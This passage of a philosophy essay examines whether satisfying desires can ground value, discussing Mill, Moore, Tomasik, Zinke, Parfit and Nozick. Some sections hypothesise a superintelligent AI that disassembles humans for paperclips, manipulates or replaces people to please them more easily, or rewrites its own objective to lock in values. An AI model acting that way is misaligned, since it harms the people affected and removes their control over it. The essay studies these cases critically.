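5. The machine would therefore try to form its own goal by making everyone's goals cohere, and Petersen thinks that doing this plausibly *is* ethical reasoning.

The third step is particularly doubtful. The machine may need to know why its designers wanted paperclips without having to adopt their purpose. People who know that a taste for sugar helped their ancestors get enough calories still drink diet lemonade. The designers' intentions would guide the machine only if its goal already referred to them, as "make whatever my designers meant by paperclips" does. The fifth step has a similar gap, because an agent could take account of everyone's goals just to predict and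 outwit them.

Petersen himself raises the best objection to his argument. If programmers specify a paperclip precisely, by its alloy, shape and size, and tell the machine to make as many as possible, there is nothing left to interpret, so the argument doesn't apply. Yudkowsky's version of the maximiser, which wants a tiny molecular shape, is very close to this. Petersen suggests that such a simple goal might be impossible for a superintelligence, because a goal may partly consist in the many means an agent could use to pursue it. He doesn't rely on this, and says that if he is wrong we would "still be in serious trouble".

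A machine with a simple, fixed goal would also be hard to win over by appealing to its interests. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way* argues that keeping humans alive to trade with them would produce some paperclips, but the machine could get more by taking them apart and using their atoms to build better paperclip factories. It would choose the policy that produces the most paperclips, and that policy would rarely also be kind to humans.

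Petersen put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. In 2020 he called the comfort his earlier paper offered "pretty cold".

### What each view implies about objectives

If Hume is right, the maximiser's objective cannot be a false theory of value, because a desire for paperclips doesn't represent anything as being the case. People who judge the machine may have a theory of value, based on what they approve of, and the machine's objective is one of the things they judge.

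For Parfit, an agent could know the correct theory of value and have an objective that conflicts with it. The maximiser could explain correctly why suffering matters and still pursue only paperclips. It would hold a false theory only if it also believed that everyone had most reason to want paperclips, and its objective does not require that belief.

For Korsgaard, to adopt an end is to treat it as worth pursuing. An agent that adopts an end therefore makes a claim about value, and that claim may be inconsistent with others the agent has to accept. But a machine that merely steers towards paperclips hasn't adopted an end in this sense.

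Street's view comes closest to treating an objective function as a theory of value. On this view, if a coherent maximiser values only paperclips, a function that counts them ranks outcomes correctly from the maximiser's standpoint. But the function doesn't explain why the ranking is correct, which is that it matches what the maximiser values. The maximiser must also value paperclips, not just be disposed to produce them. Warren Quinn illustrated this difference with a man who turns on radios for no reason.

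On Yudkowsky's view, a function could rank outcomes by how good they are if anyone could compute what we would want after enough knowledge and reflection. The ranking would be one of goodness because it would be connected to what we mean by "good". The paperclip maximiser's function has the same mathematical form but lacks this connection, so it is not a rival theory of value, and the machine can pursue it without any view about what is good.

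## Whether satisfying desires can ground a moral system

On Street's view, a coherent paperclip maximiser has reasons to make paperclips because it values them. Many people similarly believe that things are good because somebody wants them. If they are right, a function that scores outcomes by how far they fulfil desires would measure what makes outcomes good. People could also defend a whole moral system by showing that it gives them what they want.

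### Mill's proof

The best-known attempt to argue from what people want to what is good comes from John Stuart Mill, in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1863). He wanted to show that happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing desirable as an end. He did not think anyone could prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary way. But earlier in the book Mill described a "larger meaning of the word proof", which covers any considerations that could lead a rational person to accept or reject a doctrine. His own considerations go roughly like this:

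1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. Likewise, the sole evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires his own happiness, so far as he believes he can attain it.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person.
4. The general happiness is therefore a good to "the aggregate of all persons".
5. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the things that have become parts of their happiness.
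6. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and we should judge all conduct by whether it promotes happiness.

The claim that people desire only happiness looks false, and Mill agreed that people want virtue and money for their own sakes. He explained that both begin as means. Coins are originally worth no more than glittering pebbles, apart from what they buy, but a miser may come to want to have them more than to spend them. By then, Mill thought, having money has become part of the miser's happiness. Mill also considered people of firm character who do the right thing without thinking of pleasure. He attributed this to habit, which he said grows out of desire.

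### Moore's objections

G. E. Moore (1903), in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, attacked Mill's comparison of "desirable" with "visible". "Visible" means able to be seen, so seeing something proves that it is visible. But "desirable" means that something deserves to be desired, or that we ought to desire it, just as the detestable is what we ought to detest. The fact that people want something shows only that they can want it, not that it is worth wanting, since people have bad desires too.

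Moore added that Mill could not fix his argument by defining the good as what people desire. If "I ought to desire this" meant only "I do desire this", then the conclusion that we ought to desire happiness would mean only that we do desire it, which was already the argument's premise.

Moore also rejected the claim that people want only happiness. When he wants a glass of port, the thought of drinking it pleases him, and this pleasure may help cause his desire, but what he wants is the port. If he wanted only pleasure, his desire would not direct him to port rather than wormwood. He was even more impatient with Mill's example of the miser, and asked whether Mill really meant that the coins were in the miser's mind as parts of his pleasant feelings.

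Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, reads Mill more charitably. He thinks Mill largely followed Aristotle, for whom valuing something for its own sake means taking pleasure in it directly. The miser's happiness would then include his enjoyment of having coins, not the coins themselves. But Sayre-McCord calls his defence of Mill "more than half-hearted" and stops short of a full-hearted one, largely because he doesn't accept Mill's psychology.

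A lot depends on the claim that people want only happiness. Someone who rejects it but agrees that desire shows what is good has to say that virtue and coins are good as well, if people want them for their own sake. If some agent wants paperclips for their own sake, that is the same kind of evidence that paperclips are good.

### From each person's good to everyone's

Many critics have thought that Mill made a mistake when he moved from each person's happiness to the general happiness. The mistake is like inferring, from the fact that every runner in a race wants to win, that the runners as a group want all of them to win, or that any one of them does. The philosopher F. H. Bradley suggested that Mill had started from the premise that everybody desires his own pleasure and concluded either the same thing or that everybody desires everyone else's pleasure. Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian,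 objected that many separate desires, each for one person's happiness, do not add up to a desire for the happiness of all.

*John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) discusses a letter in which Mill later explained his argument. He wrote that he had meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of these must be a good, not that each person's happiness is a good to every other person. This avoids Bradley's objection, but it assumes that goods add up, and facts about what A, B and C want do not establish that. Harsanyi needed several axioms to get a sum, and critics have disputed some of them.

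In the letter, Mill also moves from what is good *to* A to what is good without qualification. Sayre-McCord tries to supply the missing step. If I want a piece of cake because it looks good to me, I have to admit that it is just as good if you get it, although I won't enjoy it. Similarly, if my happiness strikes me as good because it is happiness, and not because it is mine, I have to admit that yours is good too. Mill's argument would then resemble Kant's argument that anyone who regards her own rational nature as an end has the same grounds for respecting everyone else's.

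This only works on people who see their own happiness in that way, and Sayre-McCord acknowledges that one might doubt that everyone does. Someone who wants happiness only as *hers* can agree that you want yours in the same way, and she has not yet contradicted herself by ignoring you.

### Desire as evidence of value

Mill wrote that desire is evidence of what is desirable, a weaker claim than the one Moore attacked. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005) calls it a "principle of method". Francesco Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, works out how the argument would go if we take "evidence" seriously. He relies on the guise of the good, an old doctrine that whatever we desire appears good to us in some way. If I want a swim, swimming appears good to me. How things appear is normally some evidence of how they are, although other evidence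 can outweigh it. So my wanting a swim is some evidence that swimming is good.

On this reading, bad desires are like optical illusions. A straight stick looks bent in water, so we learn not to trust our eyes in such cases, but we still rely on them to judge the shape of other sticks. Similarly, some desires can mislead us about what is good without making all desires useless as evidence.

Orsi points out two limits to the argument. It is not conclusive, because there may also be evidence that what we desire is not desirable. And it does not justify Mill's claim that desire is the *sole* evidence of desirability. Even if nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, something else might count as evidence that it was undesirable.

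Even if Orsi's version of the argument succeeds, it gives little support to the view that wanting something makes it good. A thermometer reading is evidence that a room is warm, but heating the thermometer with a match doesn't warm the room. If desires are evidence of value in the same way, fulfilling them is worthwhile only when the things desired are good. A function that counted fulfilled desires would then measure value only indirectly, and would measure it badly in any population whose desires were mostly mistaken.

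### Radios and blades of grass

A desire theorist who defends the stronger claim must say that wanting something can make it good even if nothing about it was good before. Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios and Rawls's example of a man who counts blades of grass both cast doubt on this, though Rawls did not intend his as an objection.

In his essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw was off. He didn't turn the radios on to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn could not see how this state gave him even a weak reason to turn on a radio.

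The example targets theories on which a desire is just a disposition to bring something about. If Quinn's state counts as a desire, and if fulfilling desires is good for people, then a man in this state who spends an afternoon switching on 500 radios in an electrical shop has done something very good for himself.

A desire theorist can answer that Quinn's man doesn't want the radios on in the sense that matters. Heathwood has argued elsewhere that wellbeing depends on desires that involve genuine attraction to their object, not mere dispositions to act. Orsi discusses a similar case, quoting Mill's remark that people looking over a precipice sometimes feel a strong impulse to throw themselves down, and argues that such impulses are not real desires.

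But once we add what is missing, that addition may provide the reason that desire was supposed to provide. If the man turns on radios because he sees something good in it, his reason seems to come from that good, and his wanting to do it seems to add nothing. Heathwood takes a middle position, on which the idea of a playing radio might appeal to the man without his thinking that it is good. This position is defensible, but it makes the value of fulfilling a desire depend on a particular kind of attitude, which an agent could lack while being very good at getting results.

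We cannot dismiss the grass-counter in this way, because he cares about counting and plans his life around it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls described him as clever enough to earn a living by solving hard mathematical problems. Rawls said that we would first look for another explanation of the counting, such as that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if he really enjoys counting grass, and there is no feasible way to change him, Rawls accepted that it is his good. Other philosophers have treated this conclusion as a reason to reject the theory.

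The man enjoys counting, so a hedonist would also say that his life is going well, and the example doesn't fully separate satisfying a desire from getting pleasure. Suppose instead that he wants there to be an accurate count of every lawn in the county, works at it for forty years, and succeeds, but gets no pleasure from any of it. It is much harder to believe that his success made his life go well.

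Desire theorists can reply that we are judging the wrong thing. When we picture his life, we tend to imagine living it ourselves, and most of us would hate it. Or we notice that his life is not admirable and conclude that it is bad for him, although plenty of admirable lives are miserable. These replies have some force, but they don't help much with someone who has set both thoughts aside and still thinks the man wasted his life.

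### Idealised desires

Many desires rest on mistakes, so desire theorists often count only the desires a person would have under better conditions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant facts, at the times when they could affect her, and nobody influences her in other ways, such as by praising one answer. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. If a student wants to be a surgeon only because she thinks surgeons work short hours, her desire would presumably not survive.

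Peter Railton made a different proposal in 1986. He described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, what is good for a person is what his fully informed self would want him to want, if that self were about to be in his actual position. Railton distinguishes what the informed self wants for Lonnie from what he wants for himself, because someone who knows everything has no desire to read a guidebook, though Lonnie may need one.

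Brian Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers a more extreme case than Lonnie's, a pig whose overriding desire is to suffer brutal torture. The desire grows stronger during the torture, and the pig gets no pleasure from it. Tomasik suspects that most preferences that look perverse are ones their owners would not have if they were wiser and better informed. He also suggests that the pig's emotional system may signal that the torture is terrible, but that the signal is reversed before it reaches the system that controls behaviour. In that case, the pig's behaviour would not reflect its emotional response, and we should side with the parts of its brain that register the torture as terrible.

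This would rescue the pig, but it requires deciding which parts of a mind represent its preferences. Tomasik admits that there are several ways to idealise a person's preferences and that they may lead to very different results. He finds this troubling but still recommends choosing a plausible procedure.

Idealisation also needs a rationale, as David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We trust judgements of colour more when people make them in good light, because good light helps us see what colour a thing already is. If desires are evidence of value, we have the same reason to prefer informed desires to uninformed ones. But if wanting something is what makes it good, an informed desire can't be more accurate than an uninformed one, so we need some other reason to give it more weight.

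One answer is that Lonnie would welcome the correction. He wants milk because he thinks it will make him feel better, but the clear fluids would help him more. This explains why we should correct a person's mistakes about means, but not why we should use information to correct what they want for its own sake.

The grass-counter could pass Brandt's test. He might know everything about friendship and music, bring it vividly to mind every morning, and still want to count blades of grass. His desire would then count as rational, and so would that of a well-informed paperclip maximiser.

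### Chris, Dorothy and the domino towers

Tomasik argues more directly for preference utilitarianism, using three scenes. The first is a universe of stars and empty planets. Nobody is there to care about anything, and it seems that nothing matters and ethics does not apply.

The second universe contains only Chris, who believes that the only thing that matters is his ethical obligation to build domino towers. Tomasik writes that since this is "the only ethical principle that exists", there is "some quasi-universal sense" in which it is ethical for Chris to stack dominoes.

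Then Dorothy joins him, and her only goal is to stop domino towers from being built. If she holds her belief twice as strongly as Chris holds his, Tomasik suggests that it in some sense "exists" twice as much, so it should get twice the consideration. Building towers would fulfil a wish with a weight of 1 and preventing them would fulfil one with a weight of 2, so it is best to prevent them. Applying this to any finite number of organisms with finitely strong ethical beliefs gives preference utilitarianism.

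Most people will probably agree that nothing matters in the empty universe, but Moore would not. He asked his readers to imagine a beautiful world and a heap of filth, neither of which anyone would ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. The empty universe also doesn't favour preferences over pleasure, because a universe without desires also has no feelings. And even if nothing in it matters, it could still be true there that agony would be bad if anyone were in it, just as a law against theft can already exist on an uninhabited island where it has nothing to apply to.

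The argument is weakest in the case of Chris's universe. An ethical principle "exists" there in the sense that someone believes it, but a principle that someone believes can be false. If Chris also believed that seven eights are 54, his would be the only opinion about the product in the whole universe, but he would not be right in any quasi-universal sense.

Tomasik could reply that arithmetic is true whatever anyone believes, whereas ethics depends on what creatures care about. Street and Parfit disagree about whether ethics does depend on this, and the story of Chris doesn't show that it does. The story seems to show this only because no one is there to contradict Chris. If his one principle were that he ought to burn himself every morning, no one would contradict that either, but calling it ethical in a quasi-universal sense would be much less appealing.

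Chris could even be wrong by his own standards. He might feel obliged to build towers because he thinks dominoes enjoy being upright. The only ethical principle in his universe would then rest on a false belief.

Chris has a belief about his obligations, while Dorothy begins with a goal, which Tomasik then calls a belief without addressing the difference. Being twice as confident that something is wrong is different from wanting twice as much to stop it. If strength means confidence, whoever has the fewest doubts should prevail. If it means strength of desire, we need a common scale for Chris and Dorothy, which their separate preferences don't supply. Under either meaning, Dorothy's attitude does not literally occur twice.

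The most serious difficulty is with the rule for settling Chris and Dorothy's dispute, which counts wishes in proportion to their strength. Chris thinks towers ought to go up and Dorothy wants none, but neither thinks that wishes should count this way. If the only ethical principles that exist are those that somebody in the universe holds, this one does not exist and can't determine what is best. If it applies to them anyway, then at least one ethical principle does not depend on anyone's holding it. In that case Chris's belief was never enough to settle what is ethical in his universe, since some other principle might have applied there as well. Other rules would also resolve the conflict, such as tossing a coin or letting Chris build on alternate days.

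In a conversation that he added in 2013, Tomasik said that his view was "not moral realism" and was more like "being nice". Niceness would explain why he wants to weigh both wishes. It would also explain why he thinks pain matters even in a universe containing only a single mouse. The mouse has no ethical principle and may not even think that it wants the pain to stop, but he cares about its pain out of "an empathetic recognition" that its wishes exist. On this interpretation, the principle comes from a kind observer and covers only those to whom the observer's kindness extends.

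Tomasik's other main support for the view is the Golden Rule. He wants others to fulfil his preferences, even when something else would make him happier, so he reasons that he should do the same for them. He later noticed that this is "slightly circular", because "do unto others as you would have them do" already assumes that what people would *have*, or prefer, is what counts. A hedonist could write her own version, in which we should improve other people's happiness as we would like to improve our own. Tomasik still finds the preference version simpler and more general, since it doesn't specify what others should want.

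### Moral systems that work

Groups live by moral codes, so perhaps it was a mistake to start with one person's wants. We might judge a moral code as we judge other things people have made, by whether it serves its purpose.

Philip Kitcher developed this idea in *The Ethical Project* (2011). He argued that ethics began tens of thousands of years ago as a kind of social technology. Our ancestors lived in small groups and had some capacity for altruism, by which Kitcher meant adjusting one's own desires to what others seem to want. But the capacity was unreliable. People would share food one day and grab it the next, and their own ancestors, like chimpanzees today, had spent a lot of time making up after quarrels. Rules helped to remedy these failures of altruism, and groups with better rules did better. Kitcher counts a change in a moral code as progress when it helps the code remedy such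 failures. He explains truth in terms of progress, so that a moral claim is true, roughly, if people would keep it through any further series of progressive changes.

This gives us a standard that doesn't depend on the moral code being judged. For example, we can ask whether a rule about sharing meat reduces fights over meat. But a technology, such as the thumbscrew, can improve without becoming any more worth having. Someone can agree with everything Kitcher says about the origins of ethics and still ask why she should care about remedying failures of altruism, especially if she is strong enough to manage without other people's goodwill.

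Kitcher was aware of this problem. Moral codes have also acquired new functions, which can conflict with the original one, as when a division of labour makes a society richer and more unequal. He recommended returning to the original function on a worldwide scale, by giving everyone a serious chance of a worthwhile life. He offered this as a proposal for people to discuss together and did not claim that history had proved it. The proposal has much in its favour, but it relies on a judgement about which function to keep.

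In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to do without any such judgement. He wanted to justify moral constraints to each person using only that person's own considered preferences. Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest. Each gains 3 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, he gains 0 and the other gains 4. Whatever one farmer does, the other gains 1 more by not helping, so if each maximises his own gain, both get 1 when they could have had 3.

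Gauthier recommended becoming what he called a constrained maximiser, someone who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return. Suppose everyone else in the valley is like this, they always recognise each other, and they spot a cheat with probability q. A cheat gains 1 if they spot him and 4 if they don't, so he can expect q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4, or 4 − 3q. This is less than the 3 he would get by cooperating whenever q is above one third, so honesty can be the better strategy even if people miss more than half of the cheats.

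Critics have replied that even if it is rational to become an honest person, it may not be rational to act honestly on the one occasion when you could get away with cheating. A broader worry is that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes those with nothing to offer. Gauthier added a condition that nobody may bargain with gains made by worsening the position of others, but he accepted that such a morality still excludes animals and some severely disabled people, to whom most of us think we owe a great deal.

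Gauthier's theory gives a farmer and her neighbour each a reason to keep their agreement, because each gets more of what they want by keeping it. A gang could use the same calculation to decide how to divide a town. The theory doesn't show that what any of these people want is worth having, or that getting it is good for anyone. Gauthier didn't think it had to, because he held that value is simply a measure of preference.

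### A world of fulfilled paperclip makers

Suppose a planet's only inhabitants are ten billion machines. Each wants there to be more paperclips every day than the day before, and wants nothing else. Their moral code forbids wasting steel and sabotaging other machines' furnaces. They all obey it, production has risen every day for a thousand years, and every desire on the planet has always been fulfilled.

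The planet does better than Earth by most of the tests in this section. Its machines all want the same thing, so there are no failures of altruism for rules to remedy, and no machine could gain by cheating, as Gauthier's farmers could. If what agents desire is the sole evidence of what is desirable, all the evidence on the planet favours paperclips, and full information would not change what any machine desires. Only a hedonist would object, and only if the machines have no pleasant experiences.

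The machines could try to justify their code by pointing out that no other code would have produced so many paperclips. This would not impress a human visitor, because she doesn't think a code should produce paperclips. The machines could instead say that their code has fulfilled everyone's desires. That sounds less parochial, but it will only persuade a visitor who already agrees that fulfilling desires is good, whatever the desires are for. A preference utilitarian might regard the planet as close to ideal, but even for her, the thousand years of production would be evidence only of how much fulfilment there is, not that preference utilitarianism is correct.

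Any coherent standard for ranking outcomes succeeds when we judge it by that same standard, so this success can't help us choose between standards. If we rank outcomes by the number of paperclips, the one with the most paperclips comes first, and if we rank them by how few paperclips there are, an empty planet does.

Some standards, however, do badly when people adopt them and try to live by them. People who think constantly about their own happiness may end up less happy than people who think about something else, such as their gardens. Sayre-McCord mentions that some versions of utilitarianism may, on utilitarian grounds, require people to reject utilitarianism. This wouldn't show that those versions are false. On Mill's view, as Sayre-McCord explains it, giving evidence that a belief is true is different from showing that it would be good to adopt it.

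We can still learn something from a moral system that gives people what they want. It is likely to be stable, because few people living under it have much reason to overthrow it. Its rules are probably effective ways to get what those people want, so if we want some of the same things, such as peace or enough to eat, we have a reason to copy the rules. Its success also shows that it isn't self-defeating. We should still be a little careful in drawing these lessons, because a system can satisfy a larger share of people's desires by changing what they want.

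Every defence of an ultimate end has to assume that something is worth having. Mill began by admitting that ultimate ends can't be proved in the ordinary way, and a hedonist who points to all the pleasure in the world still has to assume that pleasure is worth having. Desire theories are no worse off than their rivals in this respect, but part of the appeal of basing morality on desires was that it seemed to avoid such assumptions. We can investigate what people want as a matter of fact, but we have to defend the claim that getting it is good for them in the same way as claims about pleasure or knowledge.

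It would not help if everyone eventually agreed, either. According to Sayre-McCord, Elijah Millgram reads Mill's proof as relying on the hope that people will come to desire the general happiness, even if most people in Mill's day did not. Sayre-McCord replies that this prediction would not be an argument for accepting Mill's principle even if it came true. The paperclip makers could make the same prediction about paperclips, and could make it come true by building more machines like themselves.

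## Producing satisfaction by changing what is wanted

A desire is fulfilled when the world matches it, so we can produce a match by changing either one. If a child wants an apple and has only a banana, her father can buy an apple or get her to want the banana. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* applies this to a starving man, whom we could feed or persuade to look forward to death. Preference utilitarians surely want us to feed him. But their theory only requires us to maximise fulfilment, and persuading him would also leave him with a fulfilled desire.

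### An objective for a powerful machine

In May 2007, a member of Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, asked whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Wei Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*, turned the question into one about the objective of a superintelligent AI. Suppose the AI scores each possible history of the world, w, by adding up its utility according to different people. Dai compares three versions of this objective, which differ in whose utilities they include:

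- U(w) includes everyone who ever exists in w.
- U′(w) includes everyone who exists when the AI makes its decision.
- U″(w) includes everyone who existed at one fixed time, T₀.

An AI that maximised U might kill everyone and create new people who were easier to please, or talk us into being happier with the universe as it is. U′ avoids this if the AI judges each option by the desires people have when it decides. It would then gain nothing by replacing those people or changing what they want.

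Dai argues that U′ is unstable because the people it includes change over time. Suppose people alive in 2030 want to keep the forests, and people alive in 2100 will want to build on them. In 2030 the AI can foresee that it will later help to cut the forests down, which is a bad result by the desires of people alive in 2030. It can prevent this by rewriting itself to maximise U″, with T₀ set to 2030. People born later would then matter only as much as people alive in 2030 cared about them.

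One commenter was content with this outcome, since many people alive today care about future generations. But if someone had built such a machine in 1700, we would now depend on how much people in 1700 cared about us. Another commenter thought that only a badly programmed AI would rewrite itself. An AI that judged each future year by the desires of the people alive in that year would have no reason to lock in its objective in 2030. Such an AI would be consistent, but it would bring back the original problem, because it could raise its score for 2100 by influencing who was alive then and what they wanted.

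Dai hoped that an approach from the economist Robin Hanson might help. It would include the preferences of past and future people, and even of people who could exist but never will. We would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's preferences. If every possible utility function had equal weight, they would cancel out, because each has an exact opposite.

### When changing a desire seems right

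Zinke doesn't think we should always rule out changing people's preferences. Suppose your teenage daughter wants to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. You can't fulfil her desire, but you could encourage an interest in painting or sport, or introduce her to punk. Or suppose a couple can afford only one honeymoon and are determined to go together, but one wants the sea and the other the mountains. They can both be satisfied only if at least one of them changes their preference.

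Helping in these cases does seem right, but perhaps not because it increases fulfilment. If you encourage your daughter to paint, she can find out what is good about painting and decide whether she likes it. A pill that replaced her love of singing with a love of painting overnight would produce just as much fulfilment, and most parents would refuse to give it to her.

The daughter might also want nobody to interfere with her ambition. Zinke replies that we should change that desire first, so that she no longer minds when we change her ambition. This reply works only if all that matters is how well her desires match the world at the end. Suppose a burglar drugs a householder so that she welcomes burglars, and then robs her. She no longer objects by the time he takes the silver, but drugging her was still against her wishes.

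Zinke then imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unfulfilled desires and creates the strongest possible desires for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. Connecting everyone to the machine would produce the greatest possible fulfilment among existing people, so a preference utilitarian who doesn't mind how fulfilment comes about should conclude that we are obliged to do it. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, even if the machine can only alter existing desires and not add new ones.

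To avoid this conclusion, Zinke suggests a "Preference Principle", under which we should fulfil people's actual desires if we can and change them only if we can't. On this view, we should feed the starving man, and we may introduce the daughter to punk. But the principle seems too permissive about desires that nobody can fulfil. A widow may wish that her husband were still alive, and few people would want to rid her of that wish.

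Zinke offers the principle only as an illustration, and doubts that a preference utilitarian could justify it or most variants of it. The natural reasons for giving priority to a person's actual desires are that she is autonomous, or that she is the author of her own preferences. If fulfilment is the only moral good, autonomy and authorship have no value of their own. People's desire to be autonomous doesn't solve this problem, because the machine could delete that desire along with the others.

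### Implanted desires

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined offering to make your life better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he would give you enough of the drug to fulfil that desire for the rest of your life. The drug would give you no pleasure. Over forty years it would add more than 14,000 strong, fulfilled desires to your life, but hardly anyone would think this made your life better.

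Parfit concluded that we shouldn't judge a life by adding up its fulfilled desires. We might instead count only what he called global preferences, which are about a whole life or a substantial part of it considered as a whole. Most people would rather not spend their lives as addicts, even with a guaranteed supply. This preference explains why the injections are bad for them, but a stronger drug might change it too, making them glad to be addicts.

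Tomasik discusses giving everyone an additional preference that 2 + 2 = 4, which would be fulfilled immediately and could never be frustrated. If fulfilled preferences are good in themselves, giving people this one makes the world better. Unlike Parfit's addict, who has to keep taking injections, people with this preference would lose nothing by having it, but it is hard to see what they would gain.

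### Adaptive preferences

People's desires often adjust to their circumstances without any drug or machine. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases like that of the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He distinguished these from character planning, in which people deliberately try to shape their own desires. The daughter is planning her character if she hears a recording of herself and decides to find another ambition, but her change is more like the fox's if pop music simply comes to seem childish after three failed auditions.

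The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting hardship often learn to want only what seems possible, so their desires and contentment can hide how badly off they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, even though widows in India tended to be worse off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh without reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger until a government programme taught them they could demand better.

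If we had counted only fulfilled and frustrated desires, the programme would at first have seemed to harm these women, because it gave them new desires that their village could not yet meet. Sen and Nussbaum concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can be well nourished. A desire theorist could reply that the women would have wanted clean water all along if they had known more about its effects on their health. This reply is plausible here, but less so for someone who knows all about a better life and has stopped wanting it.

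Not all adaptation is harmful. A pianist who loses the use of one hand and comes to love teaching has not been fooled, and it would be cruel to revive her old ambition. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends some adaptive preferences on the grounds that people endorse them on reflection. Zinke mentions Bruckner's criterion and Elster's distinction as possible ways to separate acceptable from unacceptable preference changes, but fears that neither would be justified within preference utilitarianism.

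### Three ways of counting

Tomasik observes that preference utilitarians could value either the state of having a fulfilled preference or whatever existing beings want. Only the first gives us a reason to add the preference that 2 + 2 = 4. The philosopher Christoph Fehige took another position, antifrustrationism, on which frustrated preferences make the world worse, but a fulfilled preference is no better than having no preference. In a passage Tomasik quotes, Fehige wrote that "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers."

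Fehige imagined painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving a woman called Kate a pill that made her wish for that tree to be red. He thought this did her no good.

We can compare these views by returning to the daughter. Suppose she has equally strong desires to live by the sea, stay close to her sister, have a dog and be a pop star, and only the first two are satisfied. Her parents can buy her a dog, implant ten wishes like the one about 2 + 2, or erase her desires for a dog and for stardom. We assume she has no desires about her own desires.

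| What her parents do | Fulfilled desires afterwards | Frustrated desires afterwards | Fulfilled desires out of her original four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a dog | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Implant ten wishes | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Erase two desires | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If we want to maximize the number of fulfilled desires, her parents should implant the ten wishes. Subtracting frustrated desires from fulfilled ones would not change this result, because implanting the wishes would still score 10, and the other two options would score 2 each.

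If we want the fewest frustrated desires, her parents should erase two of her desires, even though they could easily buy a dog. An antifrustrationist could reply that a desire someone no longer has still counts as frustrated if it was never satisfied. Erasing would then leave two frustrated desires, so buying the dog would be better.

More troublingly, antifrustrationism implies that a single frustrated desire is enough to make it better, other things being equal, if a person had never been born, even if a thousand of her other desires are fulfilled and she is very glad to be alive. This is because, on this view, fulfilled desires do nothing to offset a frustrated one.

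If we count only the desires people have now, the parents should buy the dog, as most of us think they should. But this method gives them no reason to help their daughter give up her hopeless ambition, since taking up painting would fulfil none of her original four desires. It also ignores desires that the women in Nussbaum's village might acquire later, and it faces the problem Dai raised about people who are not yet born.

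Children are also an awkward case for this method. Tomasik discusses a boy who wants to be a palaeontologist and later chooses another career. If his parents had counted only the desires he had at the time, they would have had a reason to stop him from changing his mind. Tomasik suggests that the boy really wanted a career he would enjoy and was only wrong about which one that would be, so changing his mind didn't frustrate his deeper desire. This explanation doesn't cover people whose values do change. For them, Tomasik would count the desires of the younger and older selves separately, and admits that weighing them against each other is tricky.

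### The experience machine

A technology could also make people feel satisfied without changing either their desires or the facts they care about. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked by stimulating your brain. You might seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while floating in a tank. In a later version, you would connect for life and not remember having done so. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers took their refusal to show that wellbeing depends on more than how our lives feel to us.

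A woman in the experience machine who wants to write a novel feels satisfied, but her desire is unfulfilled because she hasn't written one. Desire theorists can say that the machine is bad for her, whereas hedonists seem unable to. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that some people want to connect. On a desire theory, connecting would be better for them, although most people judge that a life in the machine is not a good one. An optimiser could also give everyone a desire for machine experiences before connecting them, so that they would have both fulfilment and felt satisfaction.

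Moore's objection to Mill applies here too, since wanting contact with reality doesn't prove that such contact is good for us. According to the encyclopedia, a more convincing argument is that the value of reality best explains why so many people refuse. Since about 2010, researchers have used surveys to look for other explanations.

### Survey experiments on the machine

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (about 84 per cent) preferred reality. Many of their reasons had little to do with the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected one of the scenario's assumptions, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told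 readers to ignore this.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a 2010 study. He told American students to imagine learning that their whole lives so far had taken place in an experience machine, and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. When told that their real life would be in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When told that they would instead be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half still chose to stay. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are.

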